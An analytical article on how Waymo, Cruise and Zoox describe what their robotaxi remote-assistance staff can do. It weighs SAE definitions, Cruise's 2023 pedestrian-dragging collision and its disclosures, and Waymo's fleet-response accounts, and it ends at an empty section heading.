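# How Waymo, Cruise and Zoox Describe What Their Remote Assistance Staff Can Do

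## What remote assistance is and how it differs from remote driving

Remote assistance is the industry's term for the help staff give a driverless robotaxi when its software cannot handle a situation alone. These staff work in operations centres, some of them on another continent. Three American companies have described remote assistance at length: Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet; Zoox, which belongs to Amazon; and Cruise, whose owner General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi work in December 2024. Each has presented its remote staff as advisers to a car that drives itself. How accurate that description is depends on what the staff can make a car do and whether the software can reject their input.

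### One request, step by step

AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* gives an example of a typical request. Construction equipment blocks the lane ahead, and temporary lines lead onto the shoulder, where the car is not normally allowed to drive. The automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive the car, detects the conflict and sends camera images and other sensor data to an operations centre with a request for confirmation. A worker there, called a remote agent, looks at the images and replies that the car may proceed. The ADS then follows the temporary lines around the equipment, doing the steering and braking itself.

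Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora's Responses to Request for Information* that when a request for remote assistance goes unanswered, the automated driving system (ADS) in his company's driverless lorries makes a safe manoeuvre on its own, such as pulling off the freeway. He was replying to US Senator Edward Markey, who sent seven companies questions about remote assistance in February 2026. Waymo wrote in its reply to Markey that its ADS keeps driving while it waits for an answer, resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers, and can reject the agent's answer. These statements describe the system's design, and Waymo gave no counts to support them.

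### Where the SAE standard draws the line

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. It defines an automated driving system (ADS) as hardware and software that can together perform the entire dynamic driving task (DDT) on a sustained basis. The DDT is the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic, and it has six parts: steering; accelerating and braking; watching the road and recognising what is on it; responding to what is there; planning manoeuvres; and making the car noticeable with lights, horn and signals. Choosing a destination or a departure time falls outside the DDT. SAE International calls such choices strategic and distinguishes them from tactical ones (whether to change lanes or overtake) and operational ones (split-second corrections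 to steering and brakes).

SAE International (section 3.23) describes remote assistance as "information or advice" that a person elsewhere gives a driverless vehicle so that it can continue its trip when the automated driving system (ADS) meets a situation it cannot manage. The advice may include new goals or tasks, but the ADS still performs the complete dynamic driving task throughout. Choosing destinations and start times counts as dispatching, not remote assistance, even when the same employee does both. In one of SAE's examples, a car cannot get past unannounced roadworks, and a person gives it a new path around them. In another, a car stops for a large object in its lane, and an assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the ADS to proceed.

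Section 3.24 defines remote driving as the real-time performance of part or all of the DDT by a person who is not at the vehicle's own controls. It also includes the fallback, the manoeuvre that brings a car to a safe stop after a failure. A remote driver does at least some of the watching and responding, and "has the authority to overrule the ADS" on steering and speed. Many people call this teleoperation, a word SAE International avoids because writers use it inconsistently.

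Under the standard, whether someone is a remote driver depends on who performs the driving task in real time and who has final authority over the car's movement, not on distance or equipment. Someone who stands beside a car and holds down a key-fob button while it parks itself is a remote driver, because that person watches for obstacles and releases the button if a dog runs into the way. A police officer who announces over a loudspeaker that cars should ignore a stop sign is not a driver, although an ADS may act on the announcement.

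J3016 defines terms but imposes no requirements. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme affiliated with SAE, published more practical guidance in November 2023. Its *Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* describes a process in which the vehicle collects data, a "trigger" prompts a request, and the assistant responds. It gives examples of triggers, lists data that an assistant might need, and makes suggestions about training. It also distinguishes remote assistance from remote monitoring and customer support, which may be done in the same building.

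The document's most contested addition is the principle that remote assistance is not safety-critical. Under this principle, agents help a stuck car get moving, and nobody should rely on them to notice a danger and step in. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, told AutoVision News that the guidance was "useful and timely" and left the vehicle with full responsibility for safe operation. He has since objected to how companies use it. In *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, he rejects any interpretation that gives agents no role in safety, because they help decide whether a light is red or whether a car may pass a school bus. The guidance also comes from interested parties. Interiano wrote that Aurora "led the charge" for definitions that would distinguish remote assistance from remote control.

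### A ladder of powers

"Advice" covers a wide range of inputs. The table lists them from least to most direct and shows where each falls under the SAE definitions.

| Power | Example | Place under the SAE definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a factual question | Tell the ADS whether a school bus has its signals on | Assistance |
| Confirm a manoeuvre | Approve driving on the shoulder around roadworks | Assistance |
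| Name a lane | Ask for a move to the outer lane | Assistance if the ADS performs the change, though lane choice is a tactical part of driving |
| Draw a path | Propose a line through a construction zone | Assistance, by SAE's own example |
| Change the route or order a pull-over | Send the car down another street, or have it stop at the kerb | Dispatching or assistance, provided the ADS performs the manoeuvre |
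| Move a stopped car in small steps | Have the car creep forward a short distance | Unclear: depends on who watches the road and who can overrule whom |
| Steer in real time | Work the steering and brakes over a video link | Remote driving |

An agent who draws a path for the vehicle is hard to classify, because planning manoeuvres is part of the dynamic driving task (DDT) and the agent is doing some of that planning. SAE International treats the path as advice because the automated driving system (ADS) still carries out the whole task, including deciding when and how to move. Other bodies have also had trouble describing this arrangement. A United Nations working group did not reach consensus on definitions, according to UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*; a proposed replacement text refers to support for "tactical functions" while the ADS performs the entire driving task.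 TRB's *Regulatory Assessment for Remote Assistance and Remote Driving*, the outline of an American research project, describes assistance as strategic advice, although SAE assigns strategic instructions about destinations to the dispatcher.

A pull-over order is easier to classify under J3016, which allows a user to ask a highly automated car to reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state, and has the ADS perform the stop. The robotaxi company Motional told Markey in its reply that its agents may direct a vehicle to stop in this way at an emergency scene. The classification could differ under British usage. BSI (2023), the vocabulary of Britain's national standards body, excludes any immediate safety-critical intervention from remote assistance and makes safety-critical intervention central to remote driving. An order to stop would then count as assistance if the reason was confusing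 roadworks, but not if it was given to prevent a collision.

Short, slow movements are the hardest to classify as assistance or driving. In its letter to Markey, Waymo described a tool that lets an agent prompt a stopped car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is clear of a high-speed lane. Tesla's staff can take direct control at up to 10 mph. A person who starts the movement, picks the steering angle and watches for pedestrians looks much like the driver with the key fob, but the same command is closer to advice if the ADS watches for pedestrians and can refuse to move. In describing its tool, Waymo gives the speed and steering but doesn't say who watches the road.

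The ladder ranks how directly a person shapes the car's motion, but even an answer from the lowest rung can do harm. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes an example from Austin, Texas, in January 2026. A Waymo car that had stopped for a school bus sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

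Koopman, in *Laundering Accountability with Embodied AI*, uses a thought experiment to show how little may separate such an answer from driving. He begins with a streetcar operator who only has to stop at red lights and go at green ones, and who is plainly a driver. He moves the operator to a distant room with a video feed, then replaces the pedals with two buttons, "stop" and "go". Software then takes over routine stopping and going while the operator watches, and displays the prompt "Is this light green or red?" when it is unsure. The software improves until the operator connects only when a prompt appears. A crash investigation then reveals that the button press reaches the motors through a machine-learning system. Finally, the company renames the job "remote assistant" and changes nothing else. Koopman finds no step at which the operator obviously stops being a driver. He concludes that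 anyone whose advice is very likely to change a car's behaviour in a way that affects safety should owe other road users a duty of care.

The argument assumes that pressing "go" in Koopman's streetcar is all but guaranteed to move the vehicle. An ADS that checked each answer against its own sensors, and often overrode it, would leave the agent with much less power than a driver has. The dispute therefore depends on how often, and on what grounds, each system's ADS rejects an agent's input. None of the seven companies told Markey in its letter how often this happens.

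Under SAE J3016, roles depend on how a system is designed, not on how it performs on a given day. SAE International acknowledges that no complete set of tests can verify the level of automation a manufacturer claims. A company that describes its agents' work as remote assistance under the standard is therefore stating what it intends the agents to do.

### Why the line matters

Whether agents drive or only advise most immediately affects licensing. The case for requiring a local driving licence is clear if they drive, but a company can argue for less if they only advise. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) argues that agents should generally hold a US licence in either case, because they influence how cars behave on American roads. An earlier letter from the same office to Waymo (2026) cites the federal rules for aircraft dispatchers, who need a government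 certificate although they never fly the plane. California regulates remote work on driverless cars under its own definitions.

Remote assistance and remote driving also differ in how much delay they can tolerate. Research cited by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey suggests that a 300-millisecond lag can make remote driving dangerous. The office found no research or federal standard that sets a dangerous level of lag for remote assistance, where the ADS is supposed to handle anything urgent.

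Liability is less settled. An injured person can sue a careless driver, and usually the driver's employer, for negligence. Koopman argues that if the only driver is a machine, the injured person must instead bring a product liability claim, which is expensive, difficult and more likely to fail. Koopman is an engineer and does not offer this as legal advice. A court could find an agent negligent without calling the agent a driver, since the duty to take reasonable care extends to other occupations. SAE International warns that words such as "driver" and "operate" may have legal meanings that differ from its technical definitions.

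Waymo classifies its cars as Level 4 on the SAE scale, which means that the automated driving system (ADS) must be able to reach a safe stop without human help. A system that relies even occasionally on a remote person for that fallback belongs at Level 3. SAE International does not call any of these systems "autonomous", and it regards a system that depends on outside communication for important functions as "cooperative rather than autonomous". It also discourages loose use of the word "control", which has different engineering, legal and popular meanings. Waymo uses the word in the title of a blog post about its agents, *Advice, not control* (2026).

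All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their cars request help, which bears on this claim. His office inferred that frequent requests would undermine the companies' claims to autonomy. Koopman argued more narrowly in AutoVision News that frequent requests may make a fleet costly to run, but that the danger is a car that needs help and does not request it. Both can be right, since a car may be safe and still depend heavily on people to finish its trips.

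### Blog posts, letters, testimony and filings

The companies have described what their agents can do in documents with different readers and different penalties for error. A blog post is written for passengers, reporters and investors. The company chooses what to discuss, and a misleading account mostly risks bad press, with consumer-protection or securities law as a more distant threat. In a letter to a senator, the company answers someone else's questions, but it can decline some of them and nobody signs under oath. A witness who lies under oath to a congressional committee risks prosecution for perjury, and a knowing lie to a committee's investigation can be a crime even without an oath, though an honest mistake is not. If a regulator finds a misstatement in a permit filing, it can suspend the permit and take the cars off the road without prosecuting anyone.

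Waymo published its blog post on 17 February 2026, the date on its letter to Markey, but the letter includes details that the post leaves out. In the post, Waymo says that all agents must hold driving licences and that some work abroad. In the letter, it adds that about half work in the Philippines, with licences that the Philippine authorities recognise. Waymo also told Markey, after he asked whether its staff ever drive remotely, about a tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph, which the post doesn't mention. The company withheld its incident logs and operating manuals, saying that a letter to a senator might become public.

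## Cruise's account before and after its October 2023 suspension

Cruise gave its most detailed public account of its remote agents in November 2023, having made more general statements earlier. By then, California had suspended its driverless permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and its driverless cars were off the road nationwide.

### What Cruise said from 2018 to 2022

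Axios' 2018 report *Autonomous vehicles still need help from distant humans* lists GM Cruise with Toyota, Zoox and Nissan among the companies that planned to use teleoperation "to some degree". It quotes nobody from Cruise and gives no details of Cruise's plans. It also uses "teleoperation" both for Starsky Robotics, whose staff drove lorries from an office with a steering wheel and pedals, and for Waymo, whose cars could ask a person for advice. The report is therefore good evidence that Cruise expected to need remote staff, but not that it expected them to steer.

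Four years later, most companies in the industry said they hoped to phase out remote staff as the software improved, but Cruise's founder and chief executive, Kyle Vogt, was in no hurry to do so. When an interviewer asked whether he could see a point at which Cruise would remove remote human oversight, he replied "Why?", according to Popular Science's *CEO of self-driving car company admits that humans may always be part*, which took the exchange from Reuters. Vogt said he could offer customers "peace of mind knowing there is always a human there to help". He gave a reason for keeping remote agents in these remarks but did not say what they could do. The article calls them "human drivers", but that is the writer's term, not Vogt's.

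Cruise's November 2022 safety report described what the car would do if a part failed. The engineering consultancy Exponent later reproduced the relevant table in a report that Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services. The table ranks five "degraded states" by how much driving ability the car has left. In the mildest, the car finishes its shift, then goes in for maintenance. In the worst, it brakes to a stop in its own lane, parks and turns on its hazard lights, and a field team collects it. None of the five states involves remote agents. As described, this is what Level 4 requires of the automated driving system (ADS).

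Cruise (2022) used different terms that December, when it asked the same commission for permission to carry passengers throughout San Francisco at all hours, starting with 100 cars. Its application refers to "remote operators" and quotes the commission's condition that they comply with the permit terms that apply to drivers. In the attached safety plan, Cruise wrote that passengers would learn how the car is "engineered to operate safely on its own", with no human driver. The two statements can be reconciled because the commission chose the term "remote operators", and the application uses it for staff who talk to passengers over the car's voice link, a job closer to customer support than to driving. Cruise promised to record those conversations and keep the recordings for a year.

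### The collision of 2 October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, knocked her into the path of an empty Cruise car and fled. The Cruise car also hit her, stopped, then drove forward about 20 feet with her trapped underneath.

Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what Cruise had told regulators about the collision, and Exponent studied the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, merged their two reports into a single timeline. He recommends assuming that both present the most favourable picture of Cruise possible. The main events after the car hit the woman were these:

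| Seconds after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car's front bumper hits the woman; the ADS registers a side impact |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car moves off again to pull over |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins because her body is holding the car back |
| Within 5 | Remote agents in Arizona connect to the car's video and audio |
| 5.8 | The ADS detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop |
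| 8.8 | The car comes to rest |

The ADS started the pull-over without requesting human input. Exponent found that it did so because it had mistakenly classified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a person but to pull over after a less severe one. A map error also contributed. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to stop, but the lane's edge was wrong on the map, so the ADS searched for a better place to stop. The car paused for a twentieth of a second before it moved, which left no time for a person to approve or forbid the pull-over.

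The timings rule out a person's label as the reason the car moved, though notes from a Cruise meeting the morning after the crash might suggest otherwise. Cruise staff were preparing to brief the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator, and expected it to ask why the car had moved. Quinn Emanuel reported that Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, proposed to answer that Remote Assistance had characterised the event as a "minor collision", for which the designed response was to pull over. Cruise's incident team did use the agents' description later on the evening of the crash, to rank the collision as minor. The team did not raise the ranking to the most serious level until 11:31 pm, two hours after the crash.

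### Whether the agents could have stopped the car

Once the car was moving, an agent had very little time to intervene. If the agents connected at the five-second mark, they had 0.8 seconds before the ADS began to stop the car by itself. Exponent estimates that a driver already behind the wheel takes two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. Even an agent who had been watching from the moment the car moved off, and who reacted at that speed, could have started the stop only one or two seconds sooner than the ADS did, which might have shortened the dragging but would not have prevented it. These estimates leave out latency, the time the video and any command would take to travel between San Francisco and Arizona.

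The agents might have had a better chance if the pull-over had gone as far as Cruise's software allowed. The car could look for a stopping place for up to 100 feet, which takes about nine seconds at 7.7 mph, the highest speed it reached. The car stopped after 20 feet because the woman's legs had disrupted the wheel readings. The ADS had briefly detected her legs but never classified or tracked them.

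An agent would also have needed a command that could stop a moving car, and Koopman's timeline records no attempt to use one. There is some evidence that agents could at least keep a stationary car from moving. When emergency crews arrived, they spoke to Remote Assistance through the car and repeatedly asked the agent to disable the vehicle, power it down and make sure it stayed put. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later asked Cruise for video up to when police told the agent "to disable the autonomous technology". Both requests imply that an agent could immobilise the car, but that is different from being able to interrupt a manoeuvre already under way.

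Koopman argues that the fault lay in the order of events, and that a car that has just hit something it presumes to be a person should wait for an agent before it moves, even if it briefly blocks traffic. He suspects that Cruise was under pressure to clear the road quickly because its cars had blocked San Francisco streets in earlier, well-publicised cases. His proposal would have given the agents a real safety role on 2 October. It would also make safety depend on whether an agent answers, which is hard to reconcile with the industry principle that remote assistance is not safety-critical.

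### What the agents saw

The best evidence of what the agents saw is second-hand, from notes a Cruise employee took when interviewing members of the remote team, who were contractors, on 10 and 12 October. According to the notes, one agent saw the pedestrian "flung onto hood" and said "You could see and hear the bumps." Another saw that the car "was already pulling over to the side". Quinn Emanuel learned of the two agents only after Cruise had cut much of its workforce in December. One declined an interview and the other didn't reply, so the firm could not verify either statement.

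The notes may not support Koopman's reading that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The woman landed on the bonnet at the moment of impact, before anyone had connected, so the first agent must have been describing a recording. Seconds after the collision, the car had sent Arizona a three-second clip, which had sound, according to Luu's notes on the investigation. The bumps could have come from that clip, and could have been the front wheel going over her rather than the car dragging her. The second agent saw the car moving but is not on record as saying anyone was underneath it.

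Cruise's managers disagreed about when the agents joined. At 3:45 am Wood told colleagues on Slack that the car drove forward one or two lengths during the "1st RA [remote assistance] Session". Less than three hours later the chief operating officer, Gil West, wrote that it had moved that distance "before RA connection". Luu reproduces both messages. Wood had looked at the data from the Arizona centre, while West was passing on what he had heard in a meeting. The second agent's recollection supports Wood. But the session's recording may have begun before a person was watching. Fortune (2024) concluded that an otherwise exhaustive investigation had not established exactly what the remote team saw.

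Cruise was more definite when it briefed NHTSA on 3 October. An official asked "Could RA detect that pedestrian trapped?" and Wood answered yes. He gave the same answer about the sensors, which was true of the cameras because they had her legs in view throughout, but the software had not identified what they showed. Nobody from Cruise told the officials at that meeting that the car had dragged her. Quinn Emanuel found no indication that Cruise had yet spoken to the agents connected to the car. Koopman found no sign that they or anyone else at Cruise had called the emergency services; a bystander did.

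The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October and accused the company of showing it a video that ended before the pull-over. Most of the Cruise staff at the meeting recalled playing the whole video, but over a poor connection. Vogt had left the company by 20 November (Fortune, 2023).

### The figures of November 2023

*Interesting GM Cruise robotaxi statistic*, a post by intercst on an investors' forum, quotes a passage from an early November New York Times article on Cruise's troubles. The newspaper reported that Cruise had 400 cars and 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. According to two people familiar with the operation, workers intervened every 2.5 to 5 miles. The reporters added that staff frequently had to "do something to remotely control a car" after it signalled a problem. Gizmodo complained in *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* that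 the newspaper had given little detail about what that meant.

Vogt replied on the technology forum Hacker News, and Cruise confirmed to CNBC that the comments were his. He wrote that remote agents assisted Cruise's cars 2 to 4 per cent of the time on average, and that the mileage figure referred to how often a car started a session. He said cars often did this before they were certain they needed help, and many resolved the problem before a person looked. Many other sessions were confirmation requests settled in seconds, while some took longer and involved "guiding the AV through tricky situations". He saw little financial benefit in reducing that percentage much further, which is consistent with his "Why?" the year before.

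Cruise spokesperson Tiffany Testo then told CNBC that a car started a remote assistance session every four to five miles, rather than every 2.5. She said agents answered more than 98 per cent of sessions within three seconds. There was roughly one agent for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, and agents trained for two weeks before starting. According to Testo, they gave the car "wayfinding intel" and did not control it remotely.

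These figures measure different things:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Every 2.5 to 5 miles | Interventions, according to the New York Times; sessions started by the car, according to Vogt |
| Every 4 to 5 miles | Sessions started by the car |
| 2 to 4 per cent | Share of driverless time spent in a session |
| 98 per cent within 3 seconds | How quickly sessions received an answer |
| 1 to every 15 to 20 cars | Remote agents on duty |
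| 1.5 to every car | All operations staff |
| No figure published | Sessions in which a person replied, and those in which the reply changed the car's plan |

A request is a signal from the car, and in Cruise's usage it opens a session. The car may solve the problem before anyone replies. A reply may also leave the car's plan unchanged, for example when an agent confirms that it is all right to proceed. Measuring how much the cars depended on people therefore requires the number of replies and how often a reply changed what the car did. Vogt corrected the newspaper's word "intervened" but gave neither number.

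Cruise said that its agents answered nearly every session within three seconds, and that its cars solved many problems before a person looked. These statements are hard to reconcile unless those problems lasted less than three seconds, or Cruise counted a session as answered when the connection opened, even if no one had looked at the images yet.

The staffing figures conflict less than they seem to. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes at least 4.2 people working 40-hour weeks, so having one agent on duty for every 15 to 20 cars requires employing 0.2 to 0.3 agents per car. If both figures are right, the other 1.2 or so workers per car must have had different jobs, such as recovering stranded vehicles.

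The phrase "wayfinding intel" also covers less than what Cruise said its agents did. Testo's own examples of when a car would request help were an obstructed path and an object it could not identify. SAE International defines identifying objects as part of the driving task. Vogt's word "guiding" suggests that in the longer sessions agents did something like propose a path. Neither Testo nor Vogt mentioned agents steering or braking, and Gizmodo was still asking what kinds of control the agents had.

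CNBC also asked about the collision. Missy Cummings, a George Mason University professor and former safety adviser to NHTSA, told CNBC she wanted to know whether the car had notified a person and what that person did. Cruise declined to say whether the collision had triggered a remote assistance call or whether an agent had authorised the car's movement, because outside reviews were under way. By then, Cruise had had notes from its own interviews with the remote team for about three weeks.

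### How long a session lasted

Cruise's figures allow a rough estimate of the average session's length. Cruise gave no average speed, so this estimate assumes 10 mph, a plausible figure for city driving with stops. At that speed, a car takes 27 minutes to cover 4.5 miles, the middle of Cruise's range for the distance between sessions. If the car spends three per cent of that time in a session, the average session lasts about 49 seconds.

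The estimated session length ranges from 29 seconds, if sessions occur every 4 miles and take up 2 per cent of the time, to 72 seconds, if they occur every 5 miles and take up 4 per cent. A higher average speed shortens the estimate. At 15 mph, the middle figures give 32 seconds.

Cruise's sessions averaged 49 seconds even though many requests were settled "in seconds", so the remaining sessions must have been much longer. If four out of five lasted 5 seconds, for example, the fifth would have to last nearly four minutes to produce that average. Cruise published no breakdown, but its figures imply that a minority of sessions took up most of the agents' time. These were presumably the sessions in which agents guided a car through something difficult.

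The same figures can be used to estimate an agent's workload. If each car spent 3 per cent of its time in a session, an average of 0.6 cars out of 20 would be in one at any moment, or between 0.4 and 0.8 across Cruise's range. Twenty cars would start about 44 sessions an hour, with a combined length of 36 minutes.

If the cars ask for help independently, two or more of the 20 would be in a session at the same time about 12 per cent of the time. An agent who handled only those 20 cars would be busy when more than 40 per cent of new requests arrived, and so could not have answered 98 per cent of them within three seconds. Agents who shared a queue could have. With 20 agents for 400 cars, an average of about 12 cars would be in a session, and the number would exceed 20 only about 1 per cent of the time. If each car were in a session 4 per cent of the time, the top of Cruise's range, the number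 would exceed 20 about one-eighth of the time, which makes the three-second promise look doubtful.

All of this assumes that cars run into trouble separately. Koopman cites a long line of Cruise cars that stopped in San Francisco's North Beach in August 2023. When one cause stops many cars together, the number needing help can far exceed the average, and a ratio of one agent to 20 cars is a poor guide to how long the last car will wait.

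### Whether the car could refuse

Neither Vogt nor Testo said in November 2023 that a Cruise car could refuse an agent's advice. Vogt came closest when he said that cars often resolved a problem before a person looked, but in those cases the car no longer needed an answer. His remark doesn't show what the ADS would have done with an answer that contradicted its own sensors. Testo said that agents did not control the car remotely, but a car can do its own steering and still follow every instruction it receives. The collision doesn't show whether a car could refuse advice either, because the car acted before anyone could advise it.

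Cruise's record ends in 2024, when it released the two investigation reports and lost GM's funding. Cruise had disclosed that a remote assistance session occurred every four to five miles. None of the companies that Senator Markey questioned in 2026 would give a comparable figure.

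## Waymo's 2024 explanation of fleet response

On 21 May 2024, Waymo published *Fleet response*, a blog post named after its term for its remote assistance staff. The post gave a more specific account of what these staff could do than Cruise had given six months earlier, when it summed up its own agents' work as "wayfinding intel". Waymo compared a car's request for help to a quiz-show contestant phoning a friend. Its cars were then driving tens of thousands of miles a day with nobody at the wheel in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin.

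### What agents see and what they answer

An agent who takes a request can watch live video from the car's exterior cameras next to a 3D picture of the surroundings as the car's software interprets them. By comparing the two, the agent may notice something the software has missed. The agent can also rewind, which helps if the cause of the confusion has passed out of view. Waymo did not mention sound, which Cruise's agents had.

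Agents and cars communicate mainly through questions and answers. In Waymo's example, a car reaches a construction site with cones in an unusual pattern and sends an agent a request to confirm which lane the cones are meant to close. The car's sensors can measure where each cone stands, but they can't determine what the road crew meant by the arrangement. The agent's answer removes a lane from the car's options without telling it where to go.

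One of the two videos Waymo released shows an agent's screen as a car approaches an emergency vehicle. Understanding AI's *On self driving, Waymo is playing chess while Tesla plays checkers*, a newsletter article from the same month, describes the scene as an intersection with several fire trucks. The agent has to answer whether the emergency vehicle blocks every indicated lane and whether the road is closed. If the agent answers that the road is closed, the car would presumably take another route.

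### Lanes, paths and the private driveway

Waymo said agents can influence the vehicle more directly in the most ambiguous situations. An agent can mark a lane as closed, and the ADS then chooses among the remaining lanes. An agent can also request a particular lane, and the ADS finds a gap and makes the move. In the most complex scenes, the agent can propose a path "for the vehicle to consider". Through lane requests and proposed paths, the agent takes part in what SAE International calls tactical decisions.

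According to a Hacker News user called arjie, the agent using the path tool in Waymo's examples marks where the car should end up and which way it should face, and a path then appears on the screen. A forum comment is weak evidence, but if this one is right, the agent chooses a destination a few metres away and the software works out at least part of the path to it.

Waymo's other video shows this kind of guidance on a narrow street, where a large oncoming truck blocks the car. Understanding AI reports that the agent "has the Waymo squeeze into the right lane" so the truck can pass. In the video's caption, Waymo adds that its cars traditionally don't drive across private driveways, and that the agent gave guidance "to make even more room". The word "even" suggests the car had already moved over as far as it normally would. The two descriptions are consistent if the driveway was on the right-hand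 side of the street.

The agent in this video gave the car permission to drive somewhere it usually avoids, whereas the agent in the cone example interpreted the scene. Here the truck and the driveway were both in plain view, so no fact about the street was in doubt. Waymo did not explain whether the ADS could have crossed the driveway without an agent's approval. The stated purpose was to clear the street efficiently, which fits the industry's principle that remote assistance is not safety-critical. But driveways usually cross a pavement, so the car still had to watch for pedestrians.

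Both videos are weak evidence of how often or how well agents' guidance works. Waymo chose them, and in both the guidance is sound and helps the car, according to descriptions by Waymo and Understanding AI. In its captions, Waymo calls each video "an illustrative view", which doesn't make clear whether it is a recording or a reconstruction.

### What Waymo had said before

Both the job and its name predate 2024. When Waymo applied to test driverless cars in California, in about 2018, it outlined a training course for "Fleet Response Specialists". The course lasted more than two weeks and included emergency procedures, supervised practice and a final assessment. In December 2018, Axios reported that a Waymo car in an uncertain situation could either request help from a person or "default to a safe action".

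Waymo gave a fuller description in October 2020, when it had driven only 74,000 driverless miles. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) wrote that agents could confirm what the ADS was seeing and add context. They ruled out remote control, and wrote that the ADS did not need remote assistance for anything "safety-critical or latency-sensitive". They added that an agent "may direct the AV to pull over and stop", for example because of a road closure far ahead. The car's sensors could not have detected a closure that far away, so the agent in this example must have been able to start the exchange.

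The differences between the company's 2020 and 2024 accounts run in both directions:

| Subject | Webb and colleagues on fleet operations, 2020 | Waymo's blog post, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Agents confirm what the car has detected and add context | Agents answer questions, such as which lane the cones close |
| Lanes | No mention | Agents can mark closures and request a lane |
| Paths | No mention | Agents can propose a path |
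| Pulling over | Agents may direct the car to pull over and stop | No mention |
| Remote control | Ruled out | No mention, but the ADS is "in control of the vehicle at all times" |
| Safety-critical help | The ADS does not require it | No mention |
| What the ADS does with an agent's input | It continues to perform the entire driving task | It evaluates the input and may stop |

The main disclosures in 2024 were therefore the lane requests and the proposed paths. In May 2021, The Verge's *A driverless Waymo got stuck in traffic* had already reported that remote staff watched feeds from eight cameras on each car, could not "joystick" it, and could only offer suggestions to get it out of difficulty. It did not explain what form the suggestions took.

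Waymo also changed its wording. In 2020, Webb and colleagues wrote that the fleet response team gave the ADS "information and direction". In 2024, Waymo wrote that the team gave "input" and "guidance", and that the car "takes the lead" by starting requests. That description does not obviously cover an agent who learns of a road closure and orders a car to pull over. Waymo may have withdrawn this power by 2024, or may have left it out of a short public post.

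Waymo published no figures on how often its cars needed help. It wrote that the ADS resolved "the vast majority" of such situations without assistance. Cruise had similarly said that its cars often solved a problem before a person looked. Understanding AI asked Waymo how often agents stepped in and whether they had done so during its writer's rides, which totaled more than two hours. Waymo declined to answer either question. Because the cars drove smoothly and did not hesitate, the writer guessed that requests were infrequent, but a passenger might not notice a request that an agent answered within seconds.

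Anyone could have read about fleet response in 2024, and two writers have since cited the post as proof that Waymo never hid its remote staff. But Waymo did not disclose in the post how many agents it had, where they worked or what licences they held, and the location of some agents caused most of the alarm in 2026. Miller (2026), in *Waymo's Remote Assistance Isn't Scandalous*, defends remote assistance but criticises Waymo and the rest of the industry for preferring not to draw attention to it.

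### Refusing, stopping and delaying

According to Waymo's post, the ADS evaluates an agent's input but "does not rely solely" on it, and "independently remains in control of driving". Waymo adds that the ADS continues to use other information both before and after an answer arrives, and that it may stop, even with an agent's input, if that is the safest course.

Some of what Waymo describes is delay. A car that has accepted a proposed path can wait for a gap in traffic before following it, just as a driver who has decided to turn left waits for oncoming cars. Waymo also noted that conditions may change while a request is open, which can solve the problem or alter how the car should proceed. The car may then no longer need the agent's answer, even though it has not rejected that answer as wrong.

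A stop is harder to classify, because a car that stops after an agent proposes a path may have refused the guidance, or accepted it and then met an obstacle. Waymo wrote that a stopped car may later continue by itself or need Waymo's roadside crew to drive it away, and either could follow a refusal or an obstacle. The post contains no example of the ADS rejecting an agent's answer as mistaken and acting on a different interpretation.

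A reader of the post in 2024 could have inferred from the word "evaluates" that the ADS can refuse agents' suggestions, but Waymo had not said so, and the post does not use the word "reject". The Autopian's *A Lot Of The Reactions To Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention* reproduces a February 2026 statement in which Waymo says that the ADS can "accept or reject" agents' suggestions. Waymo used similar wording that month in its blog post *Advice, not control*.

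Miller fills this gap with his own cone example, in which an agent says that the right lane is closed and the left lane is open. The ADS checks whether it can see the left lane clearly, whether anything is in it, and whether the guidance matches its sensor data. If there is a mismatch, it requests clarification, or refuses and stays in a safe state. The design is sensible, but Waymo's cone example includes no such check and ends with the agent confirming the closed lane. Miller also presents "high-level assistance" as Waymo's phrase, but it does not appear in the post.

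How much protection such checks offer depends on the kind of input. The ADS can check a proposed path with its own sensors, which will detect a wall or a pedestrian in the way. It has much less information for checking an agent's interpretation. If it could reliably identify which lane the cones closed, it would not have needed to send the question. Miller likes the comparison with phoning a friend because the contestant remains responsible for the final answer, but contestants phone when they don't know the answer, so it is hard for them to tell when the friend is wrong.

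The post also leaves unclear whether a car keeps moving while it waits. Waymo wrote that the ADS goes on using the information available to it, which could be true of a moving or a stationary car. According to Understanding AI, a car that is not fully confident slows to a stop and then asks for help. The article gives this as one reason why Waymo's taxis did not yet use freeways, where stopping to wait is difficult at 70 mph. More than a year later, Bryant Walker Smith, who studies automated vehicles at the University of South Carolina, wrote in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he did not know what Waymo's system does while it awaits assistance. He would classify the system as Level 4 if it continued to move safely or reached a minimal risk condition.

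### When the guidance was wrong

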